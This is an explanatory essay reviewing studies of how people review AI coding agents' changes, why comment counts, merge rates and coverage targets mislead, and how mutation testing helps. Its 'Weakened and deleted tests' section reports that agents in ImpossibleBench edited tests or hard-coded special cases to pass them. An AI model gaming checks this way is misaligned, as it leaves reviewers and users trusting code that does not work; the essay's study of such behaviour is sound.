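Within each kind of file, changes carry the same risk of defects whether or not reviewers discuss them. Undiscussed changes seem two and a half times as risky overall because a larger share of them are in riskier kinds of files. A manager who demanded more comments would therefore not reduce defects.

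The replication covers how much reviewers discussed, which may be a bad measure of how carefully they read, so it does not show that review is useless. Still, *Do code reviews lead to fewer code smells?* (2024) reached a similar result for a different outcome, code smells, which are features of the design, such as an overgrown function, that tend to cause trouble later. The researchers and the practitioners in their focus groups expected bad review habits to go with more code smells, but the study found little or no correlation.

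### Approving without a comment

In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) studied approvals with no comment, the entries that look most suspicious in a review log. They call a superficial review an "LGTM smell", after the abbreviation for "looks good to me". Because this smell is hard to detect automatically, they sampled changes from five large projects and compared reviews that had comments with reviews that had none.

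Reviewers left no comments on 64.7% of the changes. In a manual inspection of reviews, superficial review was 3.5 times as frequent among changes without comments. These changes also had more *late commits*, which are edits the author makes after the reviewer has approved. But there was no statistically significant difference in how often the bug reports or tasks behind the changes were reopened.

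The factor of 3.5 is informative about groups of reviews but much less so about any single review. Suppose 10% of commented reviews are superficial (an invented figure), so that 35% of comment-free reviews are. A manager who flagged every comment-free review would catch about 86% of the superficial ones, but 65% of the reviews she flagged would be sound, including those by careful experts who approved without commenting.

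The late commits are a more direct problem. If an author edits the code after approval and nobody looks again, the reviewer has approved a version that never shipped, but the log still shows an approved change. It isn't obvious why late commits are more common after silent reviews. Perhaps authors who get no feedback keep finding problems themselves.

The result for reopened issues matters most for comment counts as a metric. If comments, or the attention behind them, stopped defects from getting through, the problems behind commented changes should have stayed solved more often. There are at least three reasons why that might not show up:

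- Most comments are about readability and style, so they leave the defects where they were.
- Reviewers comment more on difficult changes, which are more likely to fail anyway. Comments could then prevent some failures without making commented changes look any safer.
- Reopening is a blunt measure. A customer who hits a new bug usually files a new report, and the old issue stays closed.

Under the second and third explanations, comments could still be useful. But a company that uses comment counts to judge how well review catches defects assumes a link that Gön and colleagues looked for and did not find. Making the counts a target would make them a worse measure, as Goodhart's law predicts, because a reviewer can add a comment to any review by typing "nice work".

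### Signs that people barely check agents' code

Agents' changes often go through review unchanged. Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *What to Cut?*, examined 1,664 merged agent-written changes to Python code in 197 projects and found that 75.6% had no revisions between submission and merge. Agents added 12,343 functions in these changes, and 97.4% of them remained at merge. In the revised changes, 9.9% of the new functions were removed before the merge.

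Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) reached nearly the same estimate in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, finding that developers accepted 74.1% of agent-written changes without modification. Only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted changes (22%) had any review comments. Developers with less experience in a project were more likely to merge an agent's change without running the automated checks.

Neither number comes with a comparable figure for human-written changes. Watanabe and colleagues also looked only at merged changes, which leaves out those that reviewers read and rejected. The share depends heavily on the agent. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) looked at 567 changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that only 54.9% of the merged ones went in unmodified.

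In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, 50.2% of agent-written changes received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones. Agent-written changes also merged several times faster, and a smaller share of them (27.8% versus 34.5%) received more than 20 comments per thousand lines. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agent-written changes generally received more comments than human-written ones, despite being smaller and merging faster. Whether agent-written changes receive more or fewer comments seems to depend on which projects and comments a researcher includes.

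It matters which comments are counted, because software now writes so many of them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them and only automated review for another 22.6%. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16% or so. Agents wrote 71.6% of the review comments. Of the human comments, 28.4% were instructions to an agent and 64.5% were direct review. Direct human review therefore makes up about 18% of all comments, and treating the total as a measure of human attention overestimates it more than fivefold.

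Many of these studies use the same dataset, AIDev, which collects agent-written changes from GitHub in 2025. They often include the same changes, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The agents that wrote those changes are also now more than a year old. Agarwal and colleagues found that merges without any human review became much rarer between mid-2025 and early 2026.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives more recent figures, from the public code of 224 organizations that develop AI. About 80% of changes with no trace of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, so that a few very active people no longer dominated the result. For people who operate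 fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%.

A review rate can be averaged across developers or calculated across all changes. Both are legitimate, but they measure different things. Suppose nine developers each submit 10 agent-written changes, and colleagues review 8 of each developer's changes. A tenth developer runs a fleet of agents that submits 200 changes, of which colleagues review 50. The average developer's review rate is 74.5%, which suggests that norms are holding. But colleagues have reviewed only 122 of the 290 changes, or 42%. The second figure is the better guide to customers' risk, because customers are exposed to the changes when they run the software.

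### What got through

Approval without comment would be more worrying if the approved code had visible problems. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) covers 438 changes in which agents reorganized code. Maintainers merged 322 of them. Of the merged changes, 129 (40%) triggered new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style, and 27 (8%) triggered new ones from a security checker. Many Pylint warnings are trivial, and a maintainer may reasonably ignore them, so the 40% isn't a rate of missed defects. But maintainers did merge some changes with problems that a free tool can find in seconds.

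*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a problem that is harder to see, which is that agents often write a new function for a job that an existing function already does. The copy works, but if someone later fixes a bug in the original, the copy keeps the bug. The researchers converted functions into numerical vectors that are similar when the functions have similar meaning, even if the wording differs. They scored each change by the closest match between any new function and any old one. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, which makes agents' changes 1.87 times as redundant by this measure.

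Huang and colleagues also ran reviewers' comments through an emotion classifier. Comments on AI agents' changes were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on people's changes. They conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant.

That is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. The redundancy scores come from 617 changes in a single project, whereas the emotions come from 3,858 changes across many projects, so nobody has shown that reviewers were cheerful about the redundant changes in particular. Comments on agents' changes were also more often sad. Reviewers have little reason to get angry at a program, and their tone doesn't show whether they did their job, since a reviewer can calmly reject a bad change or angrily approve it.

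Singh and colleagues' controlled experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), avoids the main weakness of all these studies because the researchers knew the correct decision for each revision. They asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which each participant could accept or reject. Only some of the revisions were correct. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

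Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, so complexity raised P(approve | defect). The label had no statistically supported effect, and it did not change the effect of complexity.

In the experiment, labeling code as AI-written made reviewers neither more lenient nor more careful. Huang and colleagues found little difference between agents' and people's changes on a standard measure of complexity, which counts the separate paths through a piece of code. Agents' changes could still be harder to review because there is more code to read or because the reviewer doesn't know why the agent wrote it that way, and the measure captures neither. The experiment also tested the decision to accept one suggested revision, which is a smaller task than finding a fault in a change of several hundred lines.

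### Signs that people check it more closely

Reviewers say they are harder on AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. This appears to be the same survey that produced their findings on the effort of review. While 52.7% of respondents reported high or very high initial trust in human-written changes, only 15.5% did for AI-written ones, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code. If part of a change remained uncertain and they had no time to check it, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

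Respondents also said what most often satisfied them that code was correct. For 55.2% of them, it was working through the critical cases in their heads when the code was AI-written, compared with 28.5% when it was human-written. This check is demanding and leaves no record, and it is the one a reviewer is most likely to skip when many changes are waiting.

The survey and the experiment seem to conflict. People report treating AI-written code differently, but the label made no detectable difference to what Singh's participants did. This may be partly because the survey presented the two cases side by side, which encourages people to describe a contrast. Also, an AI-written change in a real project may have no author who can explain it, which is a bigger difference than a label on a suggestion. The experimental evidence is itself mixed, since Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking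 study of 37 students who accepted machine-labeled changes slightly less often. Behavior under controlled conditions should count for more than recollection, but Singh's experiment hasn't ruled out a small effect.

Review conversations provide some behavioral evidence of extra effort. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations ran 11.8% longer when people reviewed an agent's code than when they reviewed a colleague's. The average for human-written code was 1.76 comments, so the difference is about a fifth of a comment per conversation, and it includes the agent's replies. Length can also make a discussion look more thorough than it was. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move some edits into a separate change. The agent offered to create one and then explained that it couldn't, and the reviewer complained that it should have made this clear before offering.

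The 11.8% is weak evidence for other reasons too. Only 6,519 of the 278,790 conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code. Every conversation in the dataset begins with a comment, so changes that people approved in silence are missing. Reviewers could say more when they comment but comment on fewer changes, which would reconcile this result with the 50.2% that Agarwal and colleagues found without comments.

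Questions meant to understand the code made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code but 17% on agents' code, where reviewers more often just told the agent what to do. When a person reviewed a colleague's code, 47.6% of conversations led to a related edit without any exchange with an AI. For agents' code, 17.5% led to an edit straight after the person's first comments, while about two-thirds continued with a reply from the agent. Those longer conversations could still end in an edit, so the 17.5% may understate how often comments had an effect. But it suggests that some of the extra discussion was needed to get an agent to do what a colleague would have done after one comment.

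### What happened at 655 companies

The most substantial evidence of closer scrutiny comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used company records from Jellyfish, a seller of software for tracking engineering teams. Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so the two economists could use *difference-in-differences*. They measured how review changed at a company after it adopted agents, then subtracted the change over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted them. The result is the effect of agents, provided that review would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups.

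In the August 2026 version, which covers about 700 companies, agents increased lines of code by 30% and the number of changes by 23%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the figures from a version updated November 14, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies through August 2026.

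| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Number of changes | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labor spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Woodruff, a software developer, had argued two days earlier that most teams respond to a flood of code by rubber-stamping it. He withdrew that claim after reading the paper and now thinks the typical company responds by "reading harder".

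The figures support the retraction better than they support the new claim. The average change became about 6% longer (growth in lines divided by growth in changes), so comments per line rose by about 31%, which does look like closer reading. But review labor rose by 43.4% while lines of code rose by 44%, so the effort per line stayed about the same. These calculations are rough because the estimates come from different parts of the paper and each has its own margin of error. Reviewers seem to have kept up with the extra code rather than given each line more attention, and much of the added time must have been spent waiting.

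AI reviewers, which 79.1% of the companies had adopted, may also have written some of the additional comments, although people still wrote most of the comments. The study of AI developers' public code counted only comments by people and found that comments per thousand lines were falling. These opposite trends could be due to who wrote the comments, differences between private companies and open projects, or both.

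Companies produced 44% more code, but their developers did not face noticeably more bug reports, which is the closest this literature comes to good news about outcomes. Woodruff takes the stable bug reports as a sign that reviewers are catching faults and sending the code back. They could also mean that agents write decent code, or that customers haven't found the bugs yet. Finished tasks rose by only 13.7%, so users may not have received much more software in which to find bugs. Woodruff also points out that the paper has no data on outages and that companies willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

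Chen and Stratton's estimates also cover everything a company reviews after it adopts agents, including code that people wrote, while the open-source studies track individual agent-written changes. If reviewers skimmed the agents' changes and spent longer on the rest, the company averages would not show it. I doubt this explains the whole pattern, because the growth in volume came largely from agents, but no published figure rules it out.

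### Why merge rates don't settle it

A high merge rate can mean that the code is good or that nobody checks it, and a low one is also ambiguous. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons for individual decisions. They sampled 353 rejected and 364 merged changes from 9,799 agent-written changes that had comments from people, and had two people classify each change in the sample.

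Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, such as broken tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were for workflow reasons, such as someone having already fixed the problem or the change being only a test. The researchers could find no reason for the remaining 33.1%. Maintainers rejected 37% of the 9,799 changes, so if the sample is representative, about 13 in every 100 changes were rejected for a visible technical reason. Reviewers found fewer than 13 of these failures themselves, because automated tests caught some of them.

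In 79.1% of the merged changes, there was no sign that a reviewer had edited the code or given feedback that led to a revision. Reviewers had visibly done at least one of these in 15.4%, and the rest were unclear. The figures varied greatly by agent.

| Agent | Share of changes merged | Merged changes with visible reviewer involvement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 71% | 1 of 167 |
| Cursor | 71% | 1 of 33 |
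| GitHub Copilot | 59% | 29 of 49 |
| Devin | 54% | 25 of 107 |

Reviewers hardly touched the code of the two agents with the highest merge rates. Codex's merge rate is much higher than Copilot's, but reviewers had often worked on Copilot's code before it was merged, and the rates don't show which agent's code had more defects when it shipped. Codex users may also have corrected the code in the agent's own interface before submitting it, in which case the log doesn't record that scrutiny. Peralta and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the projects in which people use each agent.

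Other work supports that explanation. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software faster. The best predictor of whether maintainers merged a change was how the project had treated earlier changes from agents. The researchers detected no difference between merged and rejected changes in the type of fix, the description, the tests or the performance measurements, though they caution that this doesn't prove there was none. Fixes that mainly deleted code were merged more often than fixes that added new mechanisms. If a project's habits predict approval and the evidence attached to a change does not, approval is weak evidence about that change.

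Adding more people doesn't seem to affect whether a change gets merged. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that changes handled by one person merged at close to the same rate as changes handled by several. This could mean that the extra reviewers approve whatever the first one approves, or that the first reviewer was usually right.

Combining the merge rate with the comment count doesn't help much in measuring scrutiny either. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found a median of two comments on merged fixes, and rejected fixes did not differ. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found slightly more comments on changes that did not merge, but comments did not predict the outcome once the researchers accounted for other factors. Failed automated checks did predict it, with each additional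 failure lowering the odds of a merge by about 15%. A manager might therefore attribute a falling merge rate to stricter reviewers when the cause was failed tests.

Even the basic rate varies between studies. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports 76.8% across 31,268 agent-written changes, which is lower than for human-written ones. The rate was 63% in Peralta and colleagues' sample, which excluded changes without human comments. The agents and the dataset overlap, so most of the gap between the studies probably comes from which projects and changes each included.

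### What review time can rule out

Review time has a similar problem, because it includes the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer. If a change waits two days and a reviewer then approves it after a ten-minute skim, its review time is two days. A colleague who starts at once and reads for 50 minutes has a review time of under an hour. At the companies that Chen and Stratton studied, time to approval rose by more than half, while review labor per change rose by only about 6%. A dashboard that showed only time to approval would make it look as if reviewers had become much more careful.

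A fast approval can still be careful. Agents often submit small changes, documentation updates and extra tests, which take less time to check than a new payment system. If a company compares approval times for agents' and people's changes without accounting for size and type, some of the difference will come from the kind of work that people delegate to agents.

A company can learn more from very short review times than from long ones. Someone who approves 2,000 lines two minutes after they appear can't have read them in that time. She may have seen the code earlier, for instance because she directed the agent, but then she was checking her own work. The company could therefore use short review times to find approvals that almost certainly involved no independent reading. A long review time doesn't show that the reviewer read the code, because she can leave the page open while she does something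 else, and reviewers can meet a required minimum time the same way.

What happens to code after the merge is closer to what a company wants to know. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) traces the fixes that follow merged agent-written changes. It also cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agents' code less often than human-written code. Their changes to agents' code are more often corrections than adaptations to new needs, while the reverse is true for human-written code. That pattern could mean that reviewers let defects through, or that developers avoid touching agents' code until it breaks. The record of corrections also omits faults that nobody has noticed.

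## Coverage targets and tests written by agents

Reviewers with too much to read rely on automated tests, and most of those Rahman and colleagues surveyed want to see the tests pass before reading an AI-written change. Managers who want to measure testing usually choose coverage, and some block a change from merging unless the tests run, say, 80% of its lines. But a test compares the code's output with an expected answer, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests may take that answer from the code. The test would then pass even if the code were wrong.

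### Three sets of tests for one wrong line

Suppose an online shop promises a full refund up to and including day 30, and an agent writes this function:

```python
def refund(price, days):
    if days < 30:
        return price
    return 0
```

The comparison should be `<=`. As written, a customer who returns a $50 item on day 30 gets nothing.

Coverage usually means *line coverage*, which counts the lines that the tests run. *Branch coverage* counts the outcomes of decisions, and each `if` has two, true and false. Branch coverage is stricter because, if an `if` only adds an extra step, one test that meets the condition runs every line but never tests what happens when the program skips the step. The body of `refund` has three lines and two outcomes.

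The first set of tests calls the function twice and checks nothing:

```python
def test_refund_runs():
    refund(50, 10)
    refund(50, 40)
```

Together the two calls run all three lines and take both branches, so line and branch coverage are both 100%, but the test can fail only if the function crashes.

The second set uses `assert`, which makes a test fail if the statement after it is false:

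```python
def test_refund_output():
    assert refund(50, 10) == 50
    assert refund(50, 30) == 0
```

Coverage is again 100%. The agent ran the function, got 0 for day 30, and recorded that as the right answer. This test is worse than no test, because a developer who later corrects the comparison will see it fail and may think she has broken something.

The third set comes from the shop's promise:

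```python
def test_last_day():
    assert refund(50, 30) == 50
```

This set fails, as it should, but it runs only two of the three lines and one of the two outcomes. A company that required 80% coverage would therefore accept the first two sets and reject this one.

*Mutation testing* is a tougher check on the tests themselves. It works like this:

1. Run the tests on the original code. They must all pass.
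2. Make a copy of the code with one small fault, called a *mutant*.
3. Run the tests on the copy. If any test fails, the tests have *killed* the mutant. If they all pass, it survives.
4. Repeat with other faults, and divide the number of mutants killed by the total to get the mutation score.

Four possible mutants of `refund` change `<` to `<=`, change `<` to `>`, return 0 instead of the price, and return 1 instead of 0.

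| Tests | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutants killed | Reveals the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 100% | 100% | 0 of 4 | No |
| Copy the current output | 100% | 100% | 4 of 4 | No |
| Follow the requirement | 67% | 50% | No valid score | Yes |

Mutation testing reveals the weakness of the first set but gives the second a perfect score, even though one of the four mutants the second set kills, the version with `<=`, is the correct program. The third set has no score because it fails at step 1.

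Tests like the first set are common in code that people wrote. In *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) emptied methods (named blocks of code like `refund`) one at a time in 14 open-source Java projects. They looked for methods that the tests ran but that could be emptied without making any test fail. On average, these made up 11% of the methods they checked in projects with unit tests, which exercise small pieces of code, and 35% in projects with system tests, which run the whole program. In one project the figure was 71%. They concluded that coverage is a usable guide for unit tests but not for system tests.

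### The dispute over suite size

The best-known evidence against coverage targets is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* by Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014). They took the developers' own tests for five large Java programs and drew 31,000 random suites of fixed sizes, from 3 to 3,000 tests. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

Suites with higher coverage generally killed more mutants, but they also contained more tests. When the researchers compared only suites of the same size, the correlation weakened in every program. They measured it with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For the date library Joda Time, τ fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, still a useful correlation. Inozemtseva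 and Holmes concluded that coverage is good for finding code that needs more tests but should not be a quality target.

At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They compared about 250 Java projects and found that coverage predicted mutant kills well and that suite size added nothing to the prediction. Gopinath and Holmes later joined other researchers who tried to resolve the disagreement in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020).

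They argue that holding test suite size fixed is the wrong comparison. Developers write a test because some behavior lacks one, not to reach a set number of tests, and this raises size and coverage together. A comparison at fixed size therefore discards much of the effect it is supposed to measure, and randomly drawn suites don't resemble the ones developers build.

They also found a statistical problem in a related study, which tested whether mutation scores predict the detection of real faults. For one fault, 23 of 6,068 available tests could detect it. A suite made of a random tenth of those tests has a probability of about 1 − 0.9²³, or 0.91, of including at least one of the 23. If nine suites in ten detect the fault, success varies so little that even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.56, which researchers usually label moderate.

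Chen and colleagues then ran a more realistic comparison on 231 real faults. They built suites by adding a test only if it ran new code, and these suites found more faults than random suites of the same size. The best method was to add tests this way until coverage stopped rising, then add tests that killed new mutants.

This largely reconciles the two sides. Coverage helps a developer choose the next test, which is close to what Inozemtseva and Holmes recommended, but 90% coverage doesn't necessarily mean a test suite is good.

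### When the agent starts from buggy code

In all of that work, the researchers could treat the code as correct apart from the faults they studied, and people wrote most of the tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated it with tests written by language models. They used 318 Java methods from a public collection of real bugs, which includes the buggy and repaired versions of each method. They gave both versions to 11 models, some in two modes, and collected 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired code and failed on the buggy code.

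The researchers calculated correlations with bug detection in three ways: over suites from all models together, within each model, and across models with one data point per model setting. They call correlations below 0.4 weak.

| Comparison | Branch coverage, correct code | Mutation score, correct code | Branch coverage, buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models together | 0.39 | 0.48 | Weak |
| Within one model | Mostly under 0.2 | Weak | Weak |
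| Across models | 0.86 | 0.86 | Weak |

When the models saw correct code, coverage was a good guide to which model wrote better tests. This held when every suite had the same number of tests. With 10 tests each, the correlation between branch coverage and test quality across models was still 0.86. Suite size mattered much less than in Inozemtseva and Holmes's study, probably because each suite covered a single method and a model wrote as many tests as that method seemed to need.

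The across-model result rests on only 13 data points, and most managers don't need to compare models. A manager whose team uses one agent wants to know which of its changes have good tests. The within-model row is closer to her situation, and in that row coverage was a poor guide to test quality even when the code was correct.

When the models were given buggy code, coverage was a weak guide in all three comparisons. One of the 318 methods checks whether two pieces of text are the same. Its buggy version treats "abc" as different from "abc" if the two are stored in different formats. A model given this version wrote a test asserting that they differ. Given the repaired version, the same model wrote a test asserting that the same inputs match. The first test is a real example of the same error as the test that expects a refund of 0 on day 30.

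Mutation scores can't help here because mutation testing requires tests that pass on the original code. Any test that exposes the existing bug fails on that code, so the researchers would have had to throw out the tests they were looking for.

Tests can protect a program from future mistakes or reveal mistakes it already has. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a change doesn't yet know whether the code is correct, so she needs tests that reveal existing mistakes. High coverage from the agent's own tests should therefore barely affect her decision, although those tests may be valuable later when someone edits the function.

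Today's agents may do better. The models in the experiment date from 2025, and their prompt contained the code and its surroundings but no separate statement of what the code was for. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which documentation helped models infer the intended behavior. An agent that reads the shop's refund policy before writing tests could produce the third set of tests instead of the second. Coverage would be the same or lower, so the reviewer would have to look at the expected answers to tell the two sets apart.

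### What happens near 100%

Newer models can also reach nearly full coverage on small programs, which causes a separate problem. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) used four prompts to get tests for 100 Python classes from ten model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the prompts asked for high or full coverage, much as a company rule would.

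Median line coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt, but average mutation scores ranged from about 84% to 96%. Across the suites that ran, mutation score correlated only weakly with line coverage (0.11) and branch coverage (0.10). Longer suites tended to kill a smaller share of mutants (r = −0.39), so more test code did not indicate better tests either.

It would be a mistake to read 0.11 as proof that running more code doesn't matter. A correlation depends on how much the two measures vary. Suppose each extra point of coverage adds half a point to the mutation score, and everything else that affects the score has a standard deviation of 8 points. If σ is the standard deviation of coverage, then

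r = 0.5σ / √((0.5σ)² + 8²)

If coverage varies widely, with σ = 16, the correlation is 0.71. If nearly every suite is close to 100% and σ is only 2, it falls to 0.12, even though a point of coverage is worth as much as before. These numbers are invented, but they show how a ceiling can hide a real relationship. Whether or not the relationship is real, a manager can't rank suites by a number that is nearly identical for all of them.

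These calculations include only the suites that ran. Depending on the model and prompt, between 7 and 84 of the 100 suites completed mutation testing. Al-Ahmad and colleagues therefore warn against using these scores to claim that models write better tests than people.

### A mandate when tests cost almost nothing

A coverage mandate pushes every team toward that ceiling. Before agents, working toward it had some value, because a developer who wrote a test by hand had to pick an input and decide what the output should be, and might then notice that day 30 ought to pay. Many developers skipped the thinking and wrote empty tests to satisfy the rule, but even those took time. An agent can run the function, record whatever it returns, and have a passing test in seconds.

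Goodhart's law applies here too. Without a coverage target, careful developers might reach 85% and careless ones 50%. If a manager requires 90% and both groups have an agent write the tests, both may report 95%, and coverage would no longer distinguish them. As in the multitask model, the target rewards developers for tests that run the code, even if nobody has worked out what the code should do.

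Some coverage mandates have legal force. A US aviation standard, DO-178B, requires a very strict form of coverage for the most critical aircraft software. Inozemtseva and Holmes doubted that this was worth the expense, because their test suites ranked almost identically under strict and simple coverage. Zhao and colleagues found the types of coverage less interchangeable for model-written tests. A strict rule may therefore add some information there, but it still doesn't show whether the tests' expected answers are right.

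Public code gives some idea of what agents' tests check. Banik's *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found that 80.2% of 86,156 edits to test files in agent-written changes contained weak or no explicit checks. That may overstate the problem, since an edit to a test's setup code needs no check of its own. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) looked at *mocks*, simple stand-ins for real components such as a payment service. Agents added mocks in 36% of the commits in which they changed tests, compared with 26% of non-agent commits that changed tests. Mocks are often sensible, but a test that mocks the payment service can pass even if the real service would reject the request.

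The largest comparison is more favorable to agents. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) analyzed 114,134 merged changes in 391 Java projects, including 18,375 changes that showed traces of an agent. Tests added with an agent's help were more likely than people's tests to check the result (odds ratio 1.71). This is compatible with Banik's figure, which has no human baseline, because people may write many weak tests too. Neither study established whether the tests' expected results were right or compared projects before and after a coverage mandate, so the damage a mandate would do remains a prediction.

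### Weakened and deleted tests

An agent that can't make its code pass a test could change the test. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Some agents edited the tests, and others added special cases to the code to produce the outputs the tests required.

Making the test files read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from writing special cases. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents then did worse on ordinary tasks, where seeing the tests legitimately helps. The models are now more than a year old, and the tasks could not be passed honestly, so the results show that agents were able to cheat, but not how often they do so at work.

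In real projects, agents seem to delete tests less often than people do. Milanese and colleagues compared changes of similar size within the same project and found odds ratios for deleting tests of 0.51 to 0.77, depending on the kind of change. If people delete tests in 10% of their changes to a project, those ratios would put the figure for changes made with an agent at about 5% to 8%. Agents also modified existing tests less often, and were more likely to add checks when they did.

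Among changes of equal size within the same project, the odds of touching test code were 1.65 times higher when an agent took part. This gap does not appear in the raw totals, where about 60% of changes touched test code with or without an agent, because some projects use agents much more than others.

This is good evidence that agents don't routinely remove tests that get in their way. It isn't conclusive, because the data include only merged changes and so omit any case where an agent severely weakened a test and a reviewer rejected the change. The researchers also counted edits without judging whether each one weakened a test, and many deletions are harmless because the code under test no longer exists.

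Overlooking outdated tests that still pass is a less obvious failure, but it may be more common. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents, including Claude Code, could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the program's new behavior. Agents work by running the tests and responding to failures, so an outdated test that passes gives them nothing to respond to. If the shop extended its refund period to 60 days, a test that checked only day 10 would keep passing, and the agent might never add one for day 45.

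### What low coverage can show

Low coverage supports a much firmer conclusion than high coverage does, because tests can't catch a fault in a line they never run.

Dipongkor and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 changes made by agents and found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java projects but only 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python changes, existing tests ran none of the changed lines. In those cases, a note that "all existing tests pass" is little more evidence of correctness than an approval from someone who didn't read the code, since the tests would almost certainly have passed whether the new lines were right or wrong.

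Only about half of the agents' code changes came with any changes to tests. When agents included tests, those tests raised coverage in 35.9% of the Java changes and 22.5% of the Python changes. People may do no better. In the 95 Java projects they could build and run, Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in how well the tests covered changes made with and without an agent.

Coverage data is useful to a reviewer even without a target. If her tool highlights the changed lines that no test runs, she knows where to read closely or ask for a test. Once the company sets a minimum, an agent can meet it with tests that run those lines but check nothing, which removes the highlighting she relied on.

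### Mutants as review comments

Google uses mutants in a similar way. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that creates mutants only in changed lines that the tests already run, with at most one per line. The author and reviewer see surviving mutants next to the code, up to seven per file. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to request a test, and a developer can mark a mutant "Not useful". Google doesn't calculate a mutation score, so there is no score to meet.

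In the refund example, suppose the tests correctly check days 10 and 40 but not day 30. Coverage is 100%, but the mutant that changes `<` to `<=` survives, and the reviewer sees it beside the line with the bug. To decide whether the mutant needs a test, she has to check the shop's policy to find out whether day 30 counts, and she will see that the original line is wrong.

The researchers analyzed almost 15 million mutants from six years of use. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed along with it (a rank correlation of 0.9). Mutants in these files also became less likely to survive, so the additional tests did more than add code. Projects that displayed only coverage showed no such rise in test changes. Projects chose whether to join, and teams that care about testing may have been more willing, but that would not as easily explain the trend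 within files.

Petrović and colleagues then examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had fixed. For 1,043 of them (70%), the buggy code would have had a mutant that survived the existing tests but was killed by the test added with the fix. Existing tests had already run that code, so a coverage report would have shown nothing wrong. The system could have given a useful warning for these bugs, but it would not necessarily have prevented them. The analysis also generated every mutant the system could make, whereas developers normally see one per line, but mutants on the same line usually survived or died together.

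Most of the evidence comes from tests that people wrote before coding agents existed. An agent that receives a surviving mutant can kill it by writing a test that records the code's current output, as the second set of tests did. Google's method relies on someone deciding what the right output is, and that check is lost if a company tells its agents to clear all the mutants before a reviewer sees them.

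Mutants also miss some bugs. The researchers inspected 50 of the 459 bugs that had no matching mutant, and for 23 they could think of no general kind of mutant that would have helped. Some of these were subtle configuration errors, and others were mistakes in the specification. A mutant of `refund` can draw attention to day 30, but if the shop doesn't refund gift cards and the agent wrote no code to handle them, there is no gift card code to mutate.

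## Human sign-off and checklists

A test can pass faulty code if its expected answers are wrong, and many companies want a person to vouch for code that an agent has both written and tested. They usually require that person to sign off before the change goes live. The rule is easy to enforce, because the tool can block a merge that lacks the signature, and easy to show to a customer or regulator.

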